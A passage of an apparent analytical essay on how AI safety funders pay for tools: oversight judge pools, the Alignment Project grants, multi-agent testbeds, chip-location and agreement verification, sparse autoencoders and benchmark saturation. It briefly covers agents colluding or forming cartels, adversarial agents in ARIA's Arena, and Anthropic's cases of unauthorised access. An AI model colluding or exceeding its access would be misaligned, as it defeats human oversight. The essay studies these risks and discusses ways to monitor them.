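If each non-specialist spends an hour on training and two hours judging, at 15 minutes a judgement, the pool supplies 16,000 judgements. Allowing for correlation, that is enough for about 18 studies of an improvement from 74% to 84%, but only one study of an improvement from 74% to 77%. A funder could therefore specify the pool in detail without knowing how many studies it was paying for, because that depends on the size of the improvement being studied.

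The pool has milestones nearly as definite as a software library's: 2,000 screened judges by one date and 500 checked questions by another. This weakens the claim that oversight infrastructure loses out on funding because nobody can specify it. How much research the pool will support is uncertain, but the same is true of a library. If nobody has built a large pool for oversight research, possible reasons include ethics approval, the work of keeping out scammers, and the lack of a team to run one.

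Human studies of oversight are also affordable. At $85 an hour, Mercor's $5 million safety fund would pay for nearly 59,000 hours of expert time if the company spent it on nothing else. A funder could start smaller by paying for 300 checked questions and seeing whether several teams want to use them before recruiting thousands of judges.

Lean could make some of these questions cheaper to study. Researchers could take long proofs that Lean has verified, have an AI explain them in ordinary language, and introduce a subtle error into half of the explanations. Judges would have to tell which explanations were sound. The researchers would know each theorem was true even if no expert had time to study its proof, although someone would still have to check each explanation against the proof. This would work for mathematics and some software, but not for questions about medical evidence or political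 judgement.

### The Alignment Project

Testing models is central to the work of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but its Alignment Project suggests that it does not favour evaluations in its grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. With £27 million available, the average is about £450,000 a project.

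Three of the grants fund work other than interpretability libraries and benchmarks. One went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues to study the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what happens when designers deliberately make a system forget. Another supports the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make training outcomes more predictable with a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. A third went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

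UK AISI designed the call to attract people from outside the field. The institute's *Our priority research areas* arranges the topics as questions for particular disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that an economist can go straight to the economics. *The Alignment Project*, the official grant notice, welcomed applicants who were only beginning to explore the subject. Some topics have much more detail than others, largely, the institute says, because of what its staff and collaborators had worked on. Open Philanthropy's list of 21 areas had the same limitation.

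The selection process took some account of measurability. In the first round the institute judged every proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and a vague idea could do badly on two of those criteria. But shortlisted applicants worked with the institute's staff to improve their plans and budgets before experts reviewed the full proposals. Nearly 60% of the shortlist won funding. A mathematician on the shortlist who had never written a plan for an alignment project could get help with it, so the institute did part of the work of making the research easier to assess.

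Grantees can also receive computing credits and regular advice from an alignment researcher. For someone new to the field, this advice may be more useful than any software.

The response is hard to reconcile with the idea that theory lacks applicants, although the 800 applications may not all have been good and the institute hasn't published how many came from each field. When OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, it said the money would let the fund support more high-quality projects that had already been vetted. The institute had evidently found more projects worth funding than it could originally afford.

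The Alignment Project refutes the strongest form of the complaint, that major funders won't pay for work whose results are hard to specify. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that they tend not to fund such work without a special effort. The institute wrote a research agenda for a dozen kinds of specialist, recruited partners and coached the applicants. This looks like a deliberate correction, and the amount of work involved suggests that ordinary funding calls were missing these researchers. It is harder to say whether the calls missed them because their results are hard to measure or because researchers outside the field had never heard of alignment.

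The project is also better evidence about theory than about human studies. Cognitive science is on the list of fields, but none of the three projects the institute chose to describe centres on human judges. Bo and colleagues thought the call's technical language might put off people who do such research. Most of the grants fund specific research questions, so they wouldn't create a participant pool for other teams unless someone had proposed one.

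The length of the grants limits what they can correct. Four Canadian projects each received $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A year is enough for an established professor to try a new problem with a student, but it is a short time for someone to leave another field, learn this one and produce work that justifies a second grant.

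The institute originally said that applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. It later said, in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Some of the people who knew how to run such a programme have left. Resolution's founders include researchers from the institute's alignment team, and one co-founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led the Alignment Project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. A theorist who missed the first round, or who needed a second grant to finish, would have to seek funding elsewhere.

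## Multi-agent environments and governance tools

Engineers could build most of what multi-agent researchers and governance specialists lack if someone specified it exactly. These needs are therefore a good test of the complaint that funders favour tools whose results are easy to measure. If funders neglect these agendas only because applicants describe projects badly, they should start funding the projects soon after receiving good descriptions.

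### What a multi-agent environment has to settle

A multi-agent environment needs tasks and a scoring rule, like an ordinary benchmark, but someone must also choose the other agents, decide what each one stands to gain, and define what counts as a bad outcome for the group.

Melting Pot, which DeepMind researchers released in 2021, is a collection of small game worlds for agents that learn by trial and error. In one of them, Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Players earn points for eating apples but not for cleaning, so each does best if the others clean. To test a group of agents, researchers put them in a world with pre-trained players that no longer learn. The score is the average number of points that the tested agents earn.

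Suppose five agents under test share the orchard with two of the fixed players. If everyone collects 30 apples, the total is 210 and the score is 30. If the five collect 40 each and leave nothing for the other two, the total falls to 200 but the score rises to 40. A researcher who wants agents that do well among strangers would prefer the second result, while one who wants the whole group to do well would prefer the first.

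Choosing the other players is just as difficult. Comparing ten models on an ordinary benchmark takes ten runs, one per model. The same ten models can form 2,002 different groups of five if a model may appear more than once, and testing each group under three sets of incentives takes 6,006 runs. No team will do them all, so researchers have to pick a few, and their findings may not hold for the rest.

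A bad outcome is easiest to define when a group can ruin a resource that all its members need. In one scenario of GovSim, a newer environment for language models, five agents fish the same lake. Each month they decide how much to catch and discuss it, and then the remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. Together, the agents can take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake indefinitely. If they keep taking more, the stock collapses, which a program can easily detect.

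Collusion is harder to define, because colluding agents may still do their visible jobs quite well. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures it by regret, which is how far a group's result falls short of the best result its members could have reached by cooperating. If the best schedule for a fleet of delivery agents is worth 100 points and the fleet scores 80 with a private channel, the regret is 20, but either poor planning or collusion could explain it. If the same agents score 95 without the channel, poor planning probably accounts for 5 of the missing points and the channel for the other 15.

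Regret is a useful measure only where somebody can calculate the best possible result. Nobody knows that result for a real market, where thousands of agents work for different owners with different goals.

### From a contest to the Arena

Funders were paying for multi-agent environments before the present wave of AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, made four grants for environments or ways of scoring them:

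| Project | Sum | Period | Planned product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest based on Melting Pot, MIT | $134,175 | 2023–24 | New scenarios and a public competition |
| Negotiation by language models, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 | A benchmark environment for conversations with people |
| Measuring cooperation, Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 | Standard measures of how cooperative an agent is |
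| Emergent norms, Washington | $293,574 | 2024–26 | GovSim and similar environments |

These grants total about $1.2 million, roughly 40% of the money on the foundation's grant list, which was last updated in December 2024. They fund research as well as tools. The foundation also gave Cornell University $123,682 for a project to find a useful definition of intent, including the shared intent of a group.

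The contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes. In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on how groups of agents can fail even if each agent seems safe alone. Agents might collude, fight, or set off chain reactions that nobody intended. The report gave funders reasons to worry about agents in groups, but a team that wanted to build a test environment still had to design one.

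*Scaling Trust* (2026), by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, sets out a programme by ARIA, the British research agency, to help AI agents make deals securely with agents they don't trust. Obadia and Greco think multi-agent settings are underserved compared with single-agent ones. Much of their plan depends on the Arena, a public testing ground that will offer benchmarks and live challenges. Anyone will be able to download a benchmark and run it on one agent. In a challenge, several agents will interact, each with a task and a set of security rules, such as a ban on leaking certain data. Some agents will enter only to make the others break their rules.

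Each agent gets one score for completing its task and another for keeping its rules. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and leaks data twice isn't clearly better or worse than one that completes 70% and never leaks, so ARIA will have to decide how much a leak matters. Both scores measure agents individually. Two sellers' agents could complete their tasks, leak nothing, and agree to overcharge every buyer, and the Arena would penalise them only if that challenge's rules forbade collusion. Obadia and Greco warn that agents that learn cryptography might use it to form cartels against people.

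ARIA offered funding before it had settled the Arena's challenges and scoring. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), a notice from that spring, invites a partner to help design, build and maintain the Arena for up to £10 million over three years. Applicants needed only a two-page proposal at first, and the initial contract would last 12 months. The partner would help decide both the challenges and the scoring, so ARIA was paying for the specification as well as the software.

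ARIA had also funded short studies to help shape the programme, some of them on the Arena's design. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one on whether agents that distrust each other can write, negotiate and follow their own rules for interacting. Marro's organisation, the Institute for Decentralized AI, now has a grant from the main programme to automate the design of such rules. The project is one of seven tooling projects on ARIA's list of first awards. ARIA is starting the theory side with two teams, one of which is training models to produce checkable proofs alongside their answers.

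ARIA had planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but *Scaling Trust*, the programme's web page, now gives early 2027. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building it with ARIA, which has released a first specification and asked the public for comments. ARIA doesn't explain the delay, but the designers had more to settle than they would for an ordinary benchmark.

Only part of the programme's budget of nearly £50 million is safety money in the usual sense. Obadia and Greco hope that agents will make it much cheaper for people to find one another, bargain and enforce agreements, so they would have an economic reason to build the Arena even if nobody were worried about dangerous AI.

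### The $10 million call

The June 2026 call that asks multi-agent researchers for well-defined milestones is worth up to $10 million, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's partners in it are Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The call has four priority areas:

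| Area | What applicants would work on |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Realistic, repeatable environments, such as virtual marketplaces |
| The science of agent networks | How abilities, instability and dangerous behaviour emerge in groups |
| Agent infrastructure | Stress tests of systems for identity, reputation and commitment |
| Oversight and control | Ways to monitor groups of agents and limit the harm they do |

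The subject wasn't entirely new to funders, since the AI Safety Fund had also invited work on verifying agents' identities. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes two tiers of grants, one of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and another of $300,000 to $1 million. Grants in both tiers last one or two years. The whole sum would pay for 10 grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners call the lack of testbeds the "first major bottleneck" in their research agenda, because work in the other three areas is hard to compare without realistic environments. They want a testbed to hold a realistic number of agents and capture how the most advanced ones behave. They also want it to contain dangerous behaviour, let other teams repeat experiments, and give researchers a principled way to tell when results apply outside it.

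The requirements for scale and realism conflict. Suppose a simulated market has 1,000 agents, each of which calls a leading model 1,000 times at one cent a call. One run costs $10,000. Ten versions of the market, with ten runs of each, would cost $1 million, the size of the largest grant available. The funders suggest using smaller models that imitate the leading ones, but then somebody has to show that the imitation is good enough. An experiment is also difficult to repeat if the model's supplier withdraws it.

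The agenda excludes "toy systems", including classical games whose results can't credibly be extended to language-model agents with tools and memory. A new project in the style of Melting Pot would probably be ineligible, even though the same foundation had funded a Melting Pot contest three years earlier. Changes in AI agents over those years had changed what research was needed.

Purely conceptual work is also out of scope, but the funders invite formal definitions of collective agency, meaning the conditions under which a group of agents acts like a single agent with its own goals. They note that some existing definitions would need too many observations and experiments to be practical. The imagined applicant who wanted to define a group's goal could therefore apply, as long as the definition led to something researchers could measure in realistic settings.

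The funders also exclude methods that depend on one party controlling all the agents. In most current deployments, a single company runs a team of agents. The call is for the more complicated systems now beginning to appear, in which agents from many organisations interact. A company has good reasons to keep its own agents under control, but much less reason to pay for the safety of a market it shares with competitors.

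The partners expected to name the winners in autumn 2026. In late October the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed the launch of the call but no awards, so it is too early to tell whether the testbeds will receive as much money as the agenda implies.

### Monitoring chips

In March 2026 more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists met in Washington to discuss technical tools for AI policy. FAR.AI, which organised the meeting, reports in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) that many sessions discussed how evaluations, standards and safety frameworks weren't keeping pace with what policymakers expected of them. So even evaluations, which funders supposedly favour, fall short of what governments need.

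Researchers had described many of the gaps well before then. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, sorts unsolved problems by what a regulator might need to do, such as verify a company's claim, and by what the regulator would examine: data, computing power, models or deployed systems. Most of the entries are research questions, so a funder would still have to turn them into projects.

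The philanthropic adviser Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, offered between $2 million and $10 million for changes to AI chips, or to the software on them, that would make it easier to check how people use the chips. One requested product was a way for a chip to prove its approximate location, which would help the United States enforce its limits on chip exports.

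The method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

distance ≤ about 100 × t

where distance is in kilometres and t is the delay in milliseconds. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't speed up the signal to make it seem nearer. A smuggler could instead extract the key and put it in another computer close to the server, which is why Longview also wanted specialists to attack the system.

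Longview's specification for this tool was unusually exact. Longview wanted accuracy to within about 100 to 500 kilometres on current Nvidia chips, and gave priority to designs that didn't need new hardware. An initial prototype existed, but it relied on the computer's main processor being trustworthy. Other parts of the call were much less settled. Longview also wanted chips that slow down without a valid licence, and asked applicants to work out how to store and protect the licence-signing keys.

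Longview encouraged applicants to send a short expression of interest and didn't require a finished plan. Like ARIA, it was prepared to help with the specification, and it offered to help strong candidates develop a research plan or find collaborators.

An accurate monitoring tool could still be of little use if the policy it supports stopped working. Many proposals for governing AI through chips assume that a large training run needs many chips in one place. Distributed training instead spreads the work across separate sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes a paper on how far this threatens such policies and on possible countermeasures. A location system might report every chip's position correctly while a developer trained a forbidden model on small groups of chips at a dozen permitted sites.

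### Verifying an agreement

Checking that two rival countries are keeping an AI agreement is harder, because each will want to hide its models and data from the other. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over 100 researchers and engineers to work on the problem. FAR.AI's account, *AViD Workshop 2026*, covers four main methods:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
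|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Security features in the hardware vouch for the code and model it is running | Users must trust the manufacturer, and the largest models are usually too big for it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The operator proves mathematically that a certain model produced an output, without revealing the model | Producing the proof has taken far longer than running the model |
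| Recomputation | A checker reruns some of the work and compares the outputs | The same input doesn't always give exactly the same output |
| Analog sensors | Instruments outside the chips measure power use and other physical signs | The measurements are noisy and show only roughly what the chips are doing |

Recomputation shows how engineers could set a target for such a tool. If a fraction f of the logged work breaks the agreement, and the checker reruns k randomly chosen pieces, the chance of catching at least one violation is

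1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the work is forbidden, 300 checks give about a 95% chance of finding some of it, but if only 0.1% is forbidden, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. These figures hold only if the log is complete, and a country that wanted to cheat would try to keep the forbidden work out of it. Researchers at the workshop discussed how to make logs secure and comprehensive. Sensors could help by showing that chips were busy when the log recorded them as idle.

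The clearest near-term use is to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could then tell whether a company had deployed the model that outsiders tested. Companies also want this because it would help them detect sabotage by their own staff. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype. Methods for checking claims about training, such as how much computing power a developer used, are less developed.

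Many of the missing specifications depend on political decisions. Governments have not agreed on which activities to forbid, so engineers don't know what to detect, how small a violation matters, or how much secrecy each side will give up. They can build parts that many agreements might use, but they can't finish a system until the agreement is written.

Several funders are paying for this work anyway. The workshop's organisers offered quick research grants, and Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people who might found or join organisations working on these problems. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures are offering about $10 million through Astralis's September 2026 call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. They think countries such as Britain, Japan and Switzerland could act as neutral parties in verifying an agreement between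 the United States and China.

That call was open to writers and meeting organisers as well as builders, so tools may get only a small part of the money. Applications closed on October 23, and Astralis aimed to reach final decisions within eight weeks, by mid-December. Most of the possible roles for these countries depend on their governments' decisions, and a grant for software would help only if a government wanted to use the software.

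### Audit software and incident records

The British government already funds audit software through Inspect, and auditors can also use METR's Hawk. Both are governance tools as well as evaluation tools, and regulators may be among their main users. Counting them only under evaluation therefore understates the funding for governance.

Auditors still lack a good way to examine a model that its owner won't hand over. At the FAR.AI workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, discussed a system for testing a model without revealing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer. This would be particularly useful for tests that contain classified information about weapons. Confidential computing is one possible basis, but current systems can't easily handle models with several terabytes of weights.

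Even with a perfect encryption method, the auditor and the company would still have to agree on what the auditor may publish. No such method would have prevented Anthropic's redactions in METR's study of AI-accelerated research. The missing specification is partly a contract or law governing publication.

Incident databases are easier to build. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, which its member countries fund, runs a separate monitor. Both rely heavily on news reports, so they can miss what happens inside companies. A database that depended on journalists would have had no record of Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access until the company chose to publish them.

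Designers of a better database would need to know which events companies must report, how soon, and to whom. Groups of agents make this harder. If one agent misreads a price, a second places an order based on that error, and a third sells in response, it isn't obvious whether to record one incident or three, or which company should file the report. The $10 million funding call covers tools for tracing a failure to particular agents and systems for tracking incidents across groups of agents, but it can't settle who has a duty to report.

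### Whether specifications released the money

The multi-agent funders give some credit to written descriptions, naming three papers that inspired their call: the Cooperative AI Foundation's risk report, ARIA's plan for Scaling Trust, and a Google DeepMind paper on general intelligence emerging from networks of specialised agents. But all three came from the call's sponsors. They show that a funder may write down what it wants before it spends, but are weaker evidence that an outsider can persuade a funder with a good description.

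The same funders trace their ideas to research from as early as 1986. Researchers spent decades describing how groups of artificial agents might behave, but their work did not attract sums like these. Then, in the 2020s, companies began to deploy agents that could negotiate, spend money and use one another's services.

Melting Pot also fits poorly with the theory that a clear specification attracts funding. In 2023 it had working software and a scoring rule, and its contest, which went on to draw 117 teams, received a grant of $134,175. In 2026 ARIA offered up to £10 million, nearly a hundred times as much, for an Arena whose challenges and scoring were still undecided. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because the grant funded a contest while ARIA's money would fund a platform over three years, and ARIA has far more to spend than the foundation. Even so, the less specified project was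 offered much more, at a time when agents were far more capable and widely used.

Politics seems to have played a similar part in chip monitoring. When Longview published its call, American export rules already suggested that data centres might show compliance by timing messages to nearby servers, so a location tool had a likely user. Longview was also willing to pay for parts of a future treaty with China, which shows that a philanthropist can act before demand is certain. But Longview wrote its most exact specification for the tool that officials could use soonest.

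The best evidence on the other side comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which invited specialists to write 16 concrete proposals on AI and science. One inspired a new billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation and a bipartisan bill. Another proposed removing a common class of security bug from software, and the specialist who wrote it won grants to explore founding a nonprofit. Outsiders did win funding with written plans, but IFP had the contacts to put those plans in front of officials and donors. IFP was also reporting its own successes, and the billion-dollar programme was for science in general.

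The former Open Philanthropy closed its call for AI governance proposals in January 2026 as part of a shift towards finding gaps itself. This shift should help with needs that the staff recognise but nobody has yet specified. However, people with excellent designs for tools the staff haven't thought of now have one fewer place to submit them.

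## Whether the funded tools proved useful and drew work from other questions

Funders pay for tools hoping they will lead to better safety research, which takes time to appear. Some well-known tools have now been around long enough for a comparison between what their makers could count and what other researchers achieved with them.

### What a feature dictionary counts

Google DeepMind paid for Gemma Scope, an unusually well-documented release of feature dictionaries, so it isn't an example of a foundation's funding choices. Grants did support SAELens and Neuronpedia, which researchers use with dictionaries like these.

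*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes training autoencoders at three points in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, one with 26 layers and one with 42. With two dictionary sizes at each point, the core release has 408 autoencoders. Including some extras, the release contains more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. Training took over a fifth of the computing used for GPT-3, and the team stored more than 20 million gigabytes of activations.

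All of that would fit easily into a grant agreement. It is harder to specify how good the dictionaries should be. Training minimises

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (number of active features)

where x is the model's activation and λ sets the penalty for each extra feature. Lieberum and colleagues reported how many features were active on average. They also swapped the rebuilt activations into the model and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next word. A dictionary can do well on both measures without containing the concepts a safety researcher needs. The team acknowledged that the field had no agreed measure of quality, and called sparse autoencoders an immature technique.

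Such measures may correspond poorly to real concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores for how interpretable features are don't distinguish a trained model from a random one, which has learned no concepts.

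Averages across features can also mislead. Suppose 90 of a dictionary's 100 features have clear labels, but each of the other 10 is active 50 times as often as each labelled one. Counting features would give a 90% success rate, although only about 15% of the activity has a clear explanation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out this flaw and tried giving more weight to the features that are active most often.

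### Losing to a simpler method

In 2025 Smith and colleagues published a more practical test. They wanted a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks that weren't in the training examples, and some only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

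The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest detectors available. It calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

from the numbers in an activation and flags the prompt if the score is high enough. Labelled examples determine the weights w. The rival detectors used dictionary features in place of the raw numbers, and only one or a few at a time. The team expected a detector with so few inputs to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and therefore to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. The results were disappointing:

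| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts |
| One dictionary feature | Failed to fit the training examples |
| About 20 dictionary features | Good on familiar kinds of prompt, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Features from a dictionary with extra training on chats | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt from the dictionary | Much worse than the probe on the originals when prompts were unfamiliar |

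The last row suggests that the dictionaries throw away information about harmful intent.

This test alone wouldn't have made Smith and colleagues change direction, but other attempts to find practical uses were also failing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which dictionaries should help a detector, and found no consistent advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly getting promising results, then losing the improvement after putting more work into the baseline. The two projects weren't fully independent, because they shared two researchers.

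The Google DeepMind team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field was over-invested in them. Several of its members had built Gemma Scope, so this is some of the best evidence that a popular kind of tool took too much effort. But they think the investment made most sense when people hoped that sparse autoencoders would transform the rest of interpretability. A funder who shared that hope could have made the same mistake without favouring results that are easy to measure.

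The team later adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, try simple methods first, and judge their understanding of a model by whether it helps solve the problem. This work is at least as easy to measure as building dictionaries. The team chose the harmful-prompt task partly because they could score the result objectively, and the task exposed a weakness in dictionaries even though they too are easy to measure. A funder could write the same kind of comparison into a grant, for example by asking a dictionary team to beat a linear probe on a task chosen by someone else.

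### What dictionaries may still be good for

Defenders can point to a success in the same project. The team used dictionary features to find that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and that a detector could exploit this difference. The team fixed the data before comparing the methods, which may have helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also uncover such problems.

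A better argument is that a linear probe needs labelled examples of what the researcher wants to detect. Someone investigating a model that misbehaves for no obvious reason has no such labels, but a dictionary at least offers a list of candidates. Smith and colleagues remain enthusiastic about this use. They also say it is extremely hard to tell which flaws are fundamental and which can be fixed, and mention a recent design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, that seems to have made substantial progress on two known problems.

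Google DeepMind has also kept working on dictionaries. It later released Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The first release had also made the negative results easier to obtain, because the team could give existing autoencoders extra training instead of building everything again. Researchers elsewhere with far less computing power could run similar checks. If a public tool helps researchers find out within a year that a method is weaker than they hoped, part of the money was well spent.

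Recent research has questioned whether a separate dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder provides, is always necessary. Interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they thought individual neurons, the units inside a network, mixed unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in one part of the network give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, and used those neurons to trace how models carry out tasks. Anthropic (November 2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

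A model already has neurons, so if they work as well as the dictionaries, nobody needs to use a fifth of GPT-3's training compute to replace them. Researchers would still want labels for the neurons and a website for searching those labels. Neuronpedia, which began as a game for labelling neurons, has adapted to one change of method and could probably adapt to another. The dictionaries are less adaptable, because each describes one point in one model.

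### How long a benchmark lasts

A benchmark's results also lose value when models improve. Coefficient Giving gave $68 million to Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

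Those two scores give a rough idea of how hard it is to build a benchmark in time. The odds of solving a problem are p / (1 − p), where p is the score. They rose from about 0.05 to about 41 in 14 months, which means they doubled roughly every month and a half. If progress on another test were as fast and as steady, the best score would change like this:

| Best score when a team starts building | After 6 months | After 12 months |
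|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 23% |
| 1% | 15% | 75% |
| 5% | 48% | 94% |

At that rate, a team that took a year to build a test on which today's models score 1% would release it when the best model already scored 75%. The funder would receive every agreed task on time but have little use for them. Mathematics may have advanced faster than other subjects, and two scores are too few to tell whether progress was steady. Even at half the speed, scores on the test that started at 5% would reach nearly 50% in a year.

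A benchmark can be worth its cost even if it is useful only briefly. FrontierMath recorded a very large change in model performance, and a saturated test can still separate weaker or less expensive models. A test that prompts companies or governments to act may also serve its purpose quickly. But anyone who compares a benchmark with another project should divide its cost by the number of months in which it can still distinguish the models that matter. A $500,000 benchmark costs about $36,000 a month if it lasts 14 months and $125,000 a month if it lasts four.

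Funders can also pay for the capacity to replace tests. Epoch AI's grant lasts three years and supports the whole organisation, so its staff can replace a benchmark without applying again. The number of finished tasks is a poor milestone for such a grant. A funder might instead ask for tests on which the best model scores under 20% at release, though a team could meet that target with problems that are hard for uninteresting reasons.

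### Tools that outlive a test

Evaluation harnesses remain usable after models master a set of tasks. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024, keeps the tasks separate from the software that runs them, so a team that needs harder tasks can add them without replacing the software.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs researchers' experiments on large models, can also remain useful when methods or models change. The US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million to build it. A researcher who switches from dictionary learning to linear probes can keep using NDIF, because both methods need access to a model's activations. NDIF's staff can also load better open models as they come out.

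Sharing also makes better use of the hardware. Suppose 20 teams each need a very large model for an hour a day. One shared copy could serve them all in 20 hours, whereas 20 separate copies would each sit idle for 23 hours a day. Sharing works only if the teams want the same model and can take turns, and somebody has to keep paying for the machines.

The four kinds of tool therefore age differently:

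| Tool | What usually ends its usefulness | What researchers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Feature dictionary | A new model or a better method | The training software |
| Benchmark | Models solve nearly all of it | The scoring software, and records of past progress |
| Evaluation harness | Nobody maintains it | Most of the code, if someone takes over |
| Shared computing service | Money for hardware and staff runs out | The software for writing experiments |

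By this standard, funders who paid for harnesses and shared computing probably got more lasting value than those who paid for single benchmarks. Harnesses are also easy to specify, so a funder who preferred easily checked software would have made some of the better choices as well as some of the worse ones. But a tool's longevity doesn't prove that it improves safety, since a harness such as Inspect can run pointless tests as reliably as useful ones.

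### How a good lead can narrow a search

Even a useful tool could do harm if it drew researchers away from better questions. Nobody has measured this well in AI safety, but economists have studied similar effects elsewhere. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) asked whether accurate information about one promising project could leave everyone worse off.

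In one numerical example from their model, five researchers choose among five projects in each of two years. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. At the end of the first year, everyone learns what the chosen projects are worth. Any number of researchers can then choose the best one and receive its full value.

If they start with no information, the five spread out across different projects and have a 67% chance of finding one worth 15. Each expects 3.6 in the first year and about 11 in the second, when they all move to the best project they have found, for a total of about 14.6 each.

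Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Someone who chooses it twice gets 12. Someone who explores alone expects 3.6 in the first year and 7.8 in the second, or 11.4 in total. So everybody chooses the known project, and nobody finds one worth 15. A lone explorer would give up only 0.6 and raise each colleague's expected total by 1.8, but has no reason to take the colleagues' gain into account.

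Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people, who played 20 rounds in groups of five. They searched five mountains for common topazes and rarer rubies and diamonds, with diamonds worth the most. In some rounds the researchers revealed one gem at the start. Revealing a ruby reduced the group's earnings by about 5% compared with revealing nothing. The groups explored far fewer mountains, and their chance of finding a diamond, when there was one to find, fell by 56%. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference.

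The researchers then looked for the same pattern in genetics. Using a database of research on several thousand diseases, they rated the best gene linked to each disease by 2000 as a weak, middling or strong lead. Diseases with a middling early lead were less likely to get a breakthrough than those with only weak leads. The difference is given as 16 percentage points in the paper's abstract, and the average delay as 2.8 years in its introduction, but the main comparison later in the paper gives 11 points and 1.7 years.

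Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, is one of their examples. A 1982 study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on that gene. They didn't identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, had only weak early leads and a similar number of papers, but scientists found its gene in 1991.

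Hoelzemann and colleagues checked whether middling leads were simply more common in diseases that are hard to solve. They used the fact that scientists tend to start with genes that people share with mice, because the experiments are cheaper. Diseases that happen to have more middling candidates among those genes were also less likely to get a breakthrough, which makes it more plausible that the early leads themselves were the cause.

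Competition weakened the effect. A moderately promising lead cut the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points in the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists, but made no significant difference in the quarter with the most. The effect disappeared in the laboratory when only one player could profit from each mountain.

### How cheaper access can widen one

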